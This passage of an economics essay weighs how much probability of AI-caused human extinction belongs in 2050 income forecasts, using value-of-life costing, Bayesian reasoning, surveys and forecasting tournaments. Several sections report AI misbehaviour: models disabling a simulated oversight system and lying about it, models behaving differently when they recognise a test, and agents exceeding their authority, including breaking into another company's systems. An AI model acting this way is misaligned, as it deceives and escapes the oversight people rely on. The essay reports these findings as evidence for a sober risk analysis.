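| Average used by Stix and colleagues | $543.5 trillion | 4.9 (world) |
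| Posner, at $50,000 per life | $600 trillion | 5.4 (world) |
| Posner's deaths at conventional values, from Parson | $24,000–60,000 trillion | 220–540 (world) |
| US population at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | 117 (US) |

The last row covers only about 4% of the people who would die. Applying the American figure to all eight billion would give $80,000 trillion, or about 720 years of world output. Economists usually use lower values for poorer countries, where people can't afford to pay as much for safety, but in an extinction this would make an American's death count for more than a Nigerian's.

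Any of these multiplications applies the $10 million figure to risks much larger than those in the choices it came from. Most Americans could pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). Avoiding certain death would be worth $10 million, which is more than most people could pay. As a risk grows, the amount people can pay stops rising in proportion because they run out of money. The compensation they would demand for accepting the risk rises faster than in proportion because they couldn't spend the money if they died, so $10 million is too little to compensate for certain death.

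It also matters that everyone would die together. A one-in-a-million chance of losing all 340 million Americans means 340 deaths on average, the same as 340 separate fatal accidents, and at $10 million per life both are valued at $3.4 billion. But people who buy a safer car generally expect their children and friends to outlive them, and can leave them money. In an extinction they would lose all of these people too, along with any chance of rebuilding. This suggests that a value taken from private risks is too low for a shared one, whereas Posner adjusts it downward.

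The objection about scale is weakest when a policy changes the probability of extinction only slightly. Cutting that probability by one in a million would be worth about $10 to each American at the standard rate, well within the range of ordinary safety decisions. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more prevention without any appeal to future generations.

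### Setting death at zero

Deciding whether to accept some risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth requires measuring the value of being richer and the value of being alive on the same scale. Economists use utility, a number for how good a person's life is in a given year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) sets the utility of being dead at zero. The choice of zero is arbitrary, but it means that a life worth living must have a utility above zero.

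The usual formulas don't guarantee this. In one of them, a year with consumption *c* has a utility of −1/*c*. The number rises as people get richer but never becomes positive, so even a billionaire would be better off dead. Jones therefore adds a constant, *ū*:

utility of a year = *ū* − 1/*c*

The size of the constant *ū* depends on how much people value staying alive. Jones starts with a 40-year-old whose life is worth $10 million and who might live another 40 years, so each year is worth $250,000. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year. The ratio is 6.25, so he takes a year of life to be worth about six years' consumption. If today's average consumption is set to 1, this ratio requires *ū* to be 7.

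The ratio is above one because the first dollars people spend each year buy food and shelter, which they value far more than what they buy with the last. The exact figure depends on the discount rate. Jones spreads the $10 million evenly over the 40 years. If people discounted later years at 3% a year, each year would be worth about $433,000, and the ratio would be nearly 11.

These numbers also give an income equivalent to death. With *ū* at 7, utility reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of today's average, or about $5,700 a year. In principle, this would be a more meaningful endpoint for the purple line than zero dollars. But the level depends heavily on the formula. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, another common choice, it is only about $100 a year. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 and plainly prefer to be alive, so the first formula cannot be right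 for them. Jones mentions a related point by the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should never be worth less than the year's consumption, since people would give up their consumption to have it. The first formula violates this rule below about $11,400 a year. It is reasonable for people near the American average but unreliable for the world's poor.

When a disaster leaves survivors, measuring total utility avoids the error in GDP per capita. If 4% of the population died and the population stayed smaller, total utility would fall by 4%. By the formula above, that is as bad as a permanent 19% cut in everyone's consumption, even though income per person might rise slightly. Martin and Pindyck, using their own model, estimate that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

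Leigh extends the idea over time by multiplying each future year's utility by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, and adding up the results. A depression lowers consumption temporarily, while extinction sets the survival term to 0 permanently. The calculation therefore doesn't need a figure for consumption per person in a world without people. This makes utility the right tool for weighing growth against survival, but the amount of risk it justifies depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

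### Counting people not yet born

The measures differ most in how they treat future generations. GDP for a given year leaves them out, and so does the value of a statistical life multiplied by today's population. Posner's doubling adds one future person for each living one, which is about as many as are born in 50 years. Jones assumes a constant population that would continue forever if extinction didn't occur. The size of that population cancels out when he compares growth with risk, because the future people who might never exist are also the ones who would enjoy the extra growth.

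Whether to count future people is a moral question that economic data can't settle. Leigh sets out two positions described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, the sum of wellbeing is what counts, so extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone with a person-affecting view could accept the $3,400 trillion as a rough measure of the American loss, while someone with the total view would think it leaves out nearly all of the loss.

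Economists who count future lives usually discount them, and the result depends heavily on the rate. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. At 3%, it is worth about 2.6 million of those future lives. People choose such rates to compare sums of money, and few would defend using them to compare lives.

Some decisions don't require a value for future generations. A regulator considering a cheap safety rule can count only people alive today and still find that the rule is worth its cost. But that value is essential for comparing extinction with a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and leaves the rest able to rebuild. Extinction would also kill the last 1%, but almost all of the remaining difference is the loss of the generations that would follow.

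## What "little empirical evidence" implies for the weight on a scenario

Wynne and Derr cite "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme line. They could mean that the evidence points against those futures, that there is no evidence either way, or that the evidence is not of a kind economists use. Evidence against extinction is a reason to lower its probability. If there is no evidence either way, the probability stays where it started, which could be high or low. Evidence of a kind economists don't use could point in either direction, and someone has to work out how to weigh it.

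Parts of the article fit each of these readings. The steady growth of US income since 1870 is evidence against the red line, which requires growth to quadruple. It is much weaker evidence against the purple line, because incomes would have followed the same path whether or not some later technology was going to kill everyone. The sentence about evidence begins with "today", which suggests that the evidence might not have arrived yet. Wynne and Derr mention that scientists take the danger seriously, but they don't treat this as a reason to give the scenario more weight, perhaps because expert concern isn't the sort of data they work with.

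The article accepts weaker evidence for the benefits of AI. As evidence that AI could speed up scientific discovery, it cites the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, a new research tool from Google and media reports of faster drug development. It calls the media reports anecdotal but still counts them in favour of the idea. That is reasonable, since anecdotes can support a modest claim. By the same standard, reports of AI systems exceeding their instructions can support a modest claim about how hard these systems are to control, though a claim about extinction needs far more evidence.

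### When missing evidence lowers a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when an absence of evidence should count. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a dangerous future and a safe one, the rule is:

new odds of danger = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the future is dangerous ÷ its probability if the future is safe)

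The odds of danger double if the evidence is twice as probable in the dangerous future, and stay the same if it is equally probable in both. The same rule applies to missing evidence, with the absence counted as the evidence. For example, a normal temperature makes flu less likely, because flu usually causes a fever, but it doesn't make a slow-growing tumour less likely, because the tumour would not have caused a fever yet.

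Nordhaus looked for a gradual build-up to a singularity. That test might not detect a risk of sudden extinction, since growth could look normal in a dangerous future as well as in a safe one.

A few years without a disaster can be only weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI already carries a 1% risk of causing extinction each year and that it carries no risk. The probability of three years without a disaster is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.0%, if the risk is real and 100% if it isn't. After three such years, the odds that the risk is real fall from 1 to 0.970, so its probability falls from 50% to about 49.2%. It would take roughly 290 years without a disaster to bring that probability down to 5%.

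Three quiet years are stronger evidence against a larger hazard. If the yearly risk under the dangerous hypothesis were 10%, the probability of that hypothesis would fall from 50% to 42%. If the yearly risk were 50%, it would fall to 11%. But if the danger starts only when machines reach an ability they do not yet have, the years before then are certain to be quiet under both hypotheses, so the probability stays at 50% until then.

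By Bayes' rule, anyone who considers danger less likely because no warning signs have appeared must consider it more likely if they do appear.

### What 200,000 years of survival can bound

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, including asteroids, volcanoes and hazards that nobody has identified. They assumed a constant hazard rate. If it were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so a risk that high is almost impossible to reconcile with the fact that people exist. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. They therefore have only modest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 87,000, though longer survival records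 give tighter bounds.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The loosest bound in the table implies a risk of natural extinction by 2050 of less than 0.2%, and the tightest implies about 0.003%. These risks are small enough that an economist can safely leave extinction by asteroid off a chart of income per person.

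The problem with this kind of evidence is that only survivors can examine it. If early humans had faced a high risk and been lucky, their descendants would still find an unbroken record of survival. To see how much this could distort the bounds, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step, such as developing language or science, that early humans had to pass before anyone could examine fossils. In their simplest model, the step can happen by chance at any time. If extinction typically struck within 1,000 years, the few lineages that passed the step would have done so unusually early and would look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than humans do. Even if the step is extremely improbable, the correction raises the bounds by less than a factor of two.

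The distortion becomes severe only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop. If it always took about 200,000 years, every species able to ask the question would have survived at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their bounds also agree with records that do not depend on human survival, such as those showing that mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years and that mammal species have typically lasted more than half a million years.

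The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they do not cover a new technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear weapons. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their loosest bound. They also urge caution about dismissing the risks of future technologies, including artificial general intelligence.

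Applying their method to AI shows how little such a short record can establish. By the one-in-ten standard, the roughly four years survived since ChatGPT's release rule out only a yearly extinction risk above about 44%. The 154 years of income data on the Dallas chart would do better if the risk had been present all along, but they would still allow a yearly risk of up to 1.5%, which adds up to about one chance in three by 2050. Nobody believes the risk was that high in 1870, but even a century and a half of good economic data is too short to settle the matter without theory.

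### The case for a very small weight

Sceptics have stronger arguments than the shortness of the record. One is that events that have never happened deserve a low starting probability. People have introduced many technologies, including several that some contemporaries expected to bring disaster, and none has ended humanity. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of 1 in *n* + 2 in the next case. That is about 1% after 100 major technologies and about 0.1% after 1,000.

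A sceptic can reasonably choose a lower number than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that every possible risk level is equally likely, which puts a lot of weight on high risks. The result also depends on which technologies are compared with AI. Looms and refrigerators could never have killed everyone, so their record is weak evidence about AI. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are closer comparisons, but there are too few of them for the formula to produce a low number.

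Another argument is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary support. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disputes about AI risk, reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's version. In his view, a claim that nobody can test is closer to religious speculation than to science, and a claim that AI will destroy humanity needs exceptional proof. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts by giving that claim a one-in-a-million chance could reach 1% only with evidence about 10,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Laboratory tests and incident reports are far weaker evidence than that.

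People can also imagine endless untestable scenarios, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet, a hostile message from another civilisation or a plague that no laboratory has made. If economists assigned a 1% probability to every scenario they could not refute, 200 independent scenarios would imply an 87% chance of extinction. Some scenarios would also justify opposite policies, since AI might kill everyone, or people might die out in a pandemic that only AI could have stopped. Economists therefore need a reason to give a scenario weight beyond being unable to refute it.

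In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines the usual argument behind warnings of superhuman machines, which goes from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to machines whose goals are fatal to people. Sixty years after Good proposed the idea, El Louadi finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no case of dangerous goals that engineers could not correct. He argues that this long absence calls for a Bayesian update towards scepticism.

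His strongest evidence concerns self-improvement. He writes that human researchers conceived every major advance of 2023–25, and that systems that tried to improve themselves in experiments levelled off after a cycle or two. Self-improvement should also have made progress cheaper, but he reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

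The evidence about who made the advances is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion had begun by late 2025, because a runaway loop would have left traces in it. The exam results are less informative because no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Most of the sixty years provide very little evidence, because a computer in 1975 could not have redesigned itself whether Good was right or wrong. Only the few years in which machines have been able to do useful research provide much evidence.

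Andreessen also argues that the extinction scenario contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to destroy the world would not be foolish enough to follow a faulty instruction blindly. A simple experiment described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, suggests otherwise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent navigated well but had learned the wrong goal, and it could have become better at navigating without correcting that goal. The experiment was harmless, but it shows that a capable system can have a mistaken goal.

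The objection about endless stories is harder to answer, and it does rule out giving the purple line weight merely because nobody can disprove it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, concede that some accounts of AI catastrophe contain more detail than the evidence supports. They reply that researchers can divide a scenario into steps and test some of them separately. Researchers cannot run an experiment on extinction, but they can measure how long an AI system works without supervision, how soon its operators notice a problem and whether they manage to stop it. They have nothing comparable to measure for a hostile message from space. This makes AI a better candidate for some weight than most imaginable disasters, but the starting probability is still open to dispute.

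### Evidence that has appeared since June 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with advice from more than 100 experts, is the most thorough review since the Dallas chart appeared. It defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would require systems that are able to undermine control, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

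Bengio and colleagues find early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would allow it. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and gave false accounts of what they had done. Models could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves onto new computers, and agents lost track of their progress on long tasks. But the length of task that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, so findings about what they cannot do go out of date quickly.

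According to the report, some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concludes that there is not enough evidence to tell whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a real risk of losing control. This matches one reading of Wynne and Derr's phrase, that the evidence does not settle the matter either way, and the report is based on much more of that evidence than Wynne and Derr examined.

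Bengio and colleagues also report that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, and that some behave differently as a result. This makes a passed safety test less reassuring. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If we initially put the probability that a model is dangerous at 10%, a pass lowers it to about 2%. But if the dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.6%. The report makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which evaluators attack a system to find its weaknesses. Failing to find risks this way does not show that the risks are low.

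In 2026, part of the debate shifted from laboratory results to reports of AI agents acting outside their authorised scope. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that agents taking a test at OpenAI in July broke into another company's systems, apparently in search of answers. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs that month. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products in ordinary use.

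Evidence from ordinary use is more relevant to the public but harder to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 incidents in which AI systems acted against users' intentions or concealed what they had done. According to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see*, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months, while online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold. The increase has since levelled off, though serious incidents have become more common. Users choose which transcripts to share and probably prefer the alarming ones. More people were also using agents, which would raise the number of incidents even if each agent behaved as well as before. Economists would want the number of incidents per task, which these figures do not provide.

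In October 2026, three US government agencies published a definition of "control incidents", which covers significant actions by highly capable AI agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight without anyone directing them to. If companies and governments record these incidents in the same way, anecdotes could gradually become the kind of data series economists are used to.

How far the incidents should move an estimate depends on how surprising they would be in a safe future. New technologies often go wrong before engineers learn to manage them. If incidents like these had a probability of 90% in a dangerous future and 60% in a safe one, someone who began with a 2% probability of danger should move to about 3%. If the probability in a safe future were only 10%, the same person should move to about 16%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that the incidents should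 most trouble people who had relied on the absence of incidents for reassurance. El Louadi could fairly answer that agents exceeding their instructions is milder than the strategic awareness or uncorrectable goals he was looking for.

### The distance from an incident to extinction

The phrase "loss of control" makes the July events seem closer to a full loss of control than they were. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used it for those events, and it fairly describes agents taking over part of a company's computing systems. But the operators regained control, so the events don't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, likewise describes the new results as early evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of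 control.

Even a full loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a typical path in which an AI system has harmful effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people then fail to survive or recover from it. Evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. The incidents of 2026 concern the start of the path. They show that agents sometimes exceed their authority and can affect outsiders when they do. In the cases described here, people intervened successfully.

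The last step is a very demanding one. People live in almost every environment on Earth, and a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all of them and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, as the review *Extinction of the human species* points out. For a person who thinks about the risk in two stages, the calculation is:

probability of extinction = probability of a catastrophe for civilisation × probability that nobody survives it

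Suppose the incidents lead this person to double the probability of a catastrophe from 2% to 4%. If one such catastrophe in 20 would leave no survivors, the probability of extinction rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The one-in-20 figure has to come from a still theoretical argument about what a hostile or indifferent machine could do to eight billion people, because the incidents don't help estimate it. Someone who believes that a superintelligent machine would leave no survivors would put that figure close to 100%, and would get a probability of extinction of nearly 4% from the same incidents.

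There is now a fair amount of evidence about the early steps of the extinction scenario, so Wynne and Derr's phrase is less accurate for them than it was. It still describes the later steps well.

### How small "not much weight" has to be

One way to decide whether a weight is small is to see how much it changes the chart's message. On the green line, which the chart presents as the reasonable case, AI raises income per person in 2050 by 3.0%, from the trend of about $114,200 to $117,600. Suppose that extinction counts as an income of zero, as on the chart, and has a weight *p*, while the green line has the remaining weight. Average income is then (1 − *p*) × $117,600, which falls back to the trend when *p* is about 2.9%. A 2.9% chance of extinction therefore cancels the whole benefit of AI. With the smaller boost of 0.2 points that appears in press accounts of the chart, the threshold is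 about 1.9%.

Small weights on abundance matter even more. Moving 1% of the weight from the trend to an outcome ten times as high adds 9% to the average, three times the gain on the green line. The red line has a similar effect, though it reaches only about $500,000, or 4.4 times the trend. The table combines the red and purple lines and gives the remaining weight to the green line.

| Weight on extinction | Weight on the red line | Average income in 2050 | Compared with trend |
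|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $117,600 | +3.0% |
| 1% | 0 | $116,400 | +2.0% |
| 2.9% | 0 | $114,200 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | $105,800 | −7.3% |
| 0 | 1% | $121,400 | +6.3% |
| 1% | 1% | $120,200 | +5.3% |

According to the last row, a future with a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of abundance has a higher average income than one with neither. A 1% chance of the red line offsets a 3.3% chance that everyone dies. Few people would accept that exchange. It looks attractive here because extinction counts as an income of zero, which is only $117,600 below the green line, while the red line is more than $380,000 above it. Average income is a poor guide to whether the risk is worth taking, but it shows how sensitive the chart is to the weights that Wynne and Derr leave unstated.

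The weight on extinction would have to be below about 0.3% to change the average by less than a tenth of the green line's gain. The weight on the red line, which shows abundance, would have to be below about 0.09%. An economist who wants to ignore both lines therefore has to be more confident in dismissing abundance than extinction. Saying "not much weight" for both leaves out this difference.

The median, which income is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, barely changes with any of this. It is the green line's $117,600 in every row of the table, and it would stay there even with a 49% chance of extinction if the green line had the remaining 51%. More realistically, ordinary outcomes would be spread around the green line. If their standard deviation were 10%, a 3% weight on extinction would lower the median by about 0.4%. Two economists could therefore publish the same central line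 even if one thinks extinction is a remote possibility and the other thinks it is almost as likely as not.

A pension fund needs to know how much its members will earn if they survive, and can reasonably plan around the green line without estimating the probability of extinction, but a government deciding how fast to let AI develop needs that probability. A 2.9% risk by 2050 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.11% a year, roughly 16 times the loosest bound on the risk of natural extinction. Neither the fossil record nor four years of experience with chatbots can rule out a risk of that size from AI. Any estimate has to come from people's judgement, for instance through surveys or forecasting tournaments.

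## Getting a probability from surveys, forecasters and market prices

The largest collection of such judgements comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. For one question, respondents assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The question gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome, and respondents assigned that outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

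About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Since 64% of respondents put some probability on both extremes, most would have a reason to keep both the red line (abundance) and the purple line (extinction) on the Dallas chart.

### How wording changes researchers' answers

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly. They used three wordings and gave each respondent only one of them, chosen at random.

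| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers in the last row are too high to be consistent with those in the first. Extinction from losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median and mean were both higher. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years barely lowered the answers, so either researchers expect almost all of the danger within a century or they paid little attention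 to the limit.

All three wordings include disempowerment, which people could survive, so none of them measures the purple line alone.

The choice of average matters as much as the wording. An economist who wants the expected loss and trusts every respondent equally would use the mean, while one who wants a typical opinion would use the median. For the first question in the table, the mean is 16% and the median is 5%, because a pessimistic minority pulls the mean up.

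Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but leaves room for bias. Among those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others would have done so, to 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range can't be narrowed from the survey alone.

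In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the first question, and the median fell between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the large difference from the earlier answers, though they also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of writing a number.

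AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher probabilities. They may have learned something the others missed, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

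Researchers' views on timing have changed more than their views on danger. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10% for the two question wordings used in both years. AI Impacts published another edition in September 2026, which is the better source for current opinion.

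### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether argument would improve on the first reactions that surveys collect. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and similar dangers. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast well.

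At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that the organisers had expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to agree.

Participants had little incentive to agree. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for the distant questions the organisers relied partly on rewards for predicting what other participants would say. The experts and superforecasters also had reasons to discount each other's views. People often become experts on the dangers of AI because they already fear it, while superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that are resolved within a year or two.

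The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, in spring 2023, with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and weeks of discussion barely changed either group's estimate.

The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to a question like this would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%,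 that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, including through extinction or a large fall in population. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would happen.

To make these estimates comparable with the Dallas chart, the last column below converts each one to a probability over 26 years, the length of the future period the chart covers. The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, which probably misrepresents the timing.

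| Group | Outcome | Median | Over 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 1.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.13% |
| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 7% |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.04% |

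A 2.9% chance of extinction by 2050 would cancel the green line's gain. The superforecasters' figure would cancel less than a twentieth of it, so an economist who agreed with them could reasonably leave extinction out of the average. The tournament experts' figure would cancel about a third, which is too much to ignore.

### Whether accurate forecasters see less risk

One way to choose between the groups is to compare how well they predicted recent events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. People who did well on these questions were no more likely than people who did badly to see a high or a low risk of extinction.

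Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of danger, at least where those estimates depended on slow progress. But forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve could still be right that people would keep control of it.

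The difference between experts and superforecasters is no longer so consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 panel's estimates of when an AI model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028 and the median expert 2030. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours. If that length doubled every seven months, roughly the average pace since 2019, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, earlier than either group's median forecast.

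Forecasters can interpret the same new evidence differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how they responded to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release. Those who expected governments to restrict AI early took this as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived, while those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. The report also includes a forecast that people will be able to check. If AI progress is rapid, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

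The public's estimates are much less stable than those of specialists. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events and their odds. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million. People who have to write a percentage may choose a small whole number to mean "very unlikely", without meaning one chance in 20 or 50. Specialists are more used to thinking about small probabilities, which should reduce the effect but may not remove it.

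### The case against using these numbers

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They considered the usual ways of justifying a probability and found that none works for this case.

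An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, but there is no record of other species that built machines more capable than themselves. Counting smaller accidents doesn't solve this. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths from AI would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

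An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact without having seen one, because the laws of motion are well established. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how societies will respond, so the probability of extinction has to come from personal judgement. People can reasonably trust a forecaster who has a good record on similar questions, but no one has a record of predicting human extinction.

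Even with a perfect record of events, it would take a long time to tell which of the tournament's two groups was better calibrated. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of reaching 2100 and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Determining whether 3% or 0.38% is the more accurate estimate of the risk would take many comparable questions. After 100 independent questions on which nothing happened, the evidence would favour the lower figure by about 14 to 1. There is only one question about whether AI causes human extinction, and if it does, no one will be alive to assess the forecasts.

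The surveys and the tournament largely support Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. Researchers gave a higher probability to a narrower event, the public's answers changed by a factor of nearly a million, and near-term accuracy didn't show whose view of the distant risk was better. These results make it hard to defend any estimate to the nearest percentage point, but they don't make all estimates equally reasonable. Someone who claims 99% or one in a billion needs a much stronger argument than someone who says the risk is between 0.1% and 10%.

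In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees with Wynne and Derr, in the same words, that there is "little empirical evidence", but accepts that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available. He recommends that policymakers supplement that judgement with methods that don't need a probability.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that leaving out a probability also implies one. An economist who averages several growth scenarios and omits extinction gets the same result as one who gives it zero probability. Similarly, if a government values each American life at $10 million and rejects a $3.4 billion programme that it expects to halve the risk of extinction, it is acting as though that risk were below about two in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to people who confidently call the risk negligible, since they have no reference class or track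 record either.

The reply doesn't apply to every omission. An income forecast can be explicitly conditional on no catastrophe happening, which leaves the probability of one open. The government might also have rejected the programme because it doubted the programme would work. But once someone uses a forecast to decide whether the benefits of AI justify its dangers, leaving out the probability of catastrophe has the same effect as setting it to zero.

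### Interest rates as a forecast

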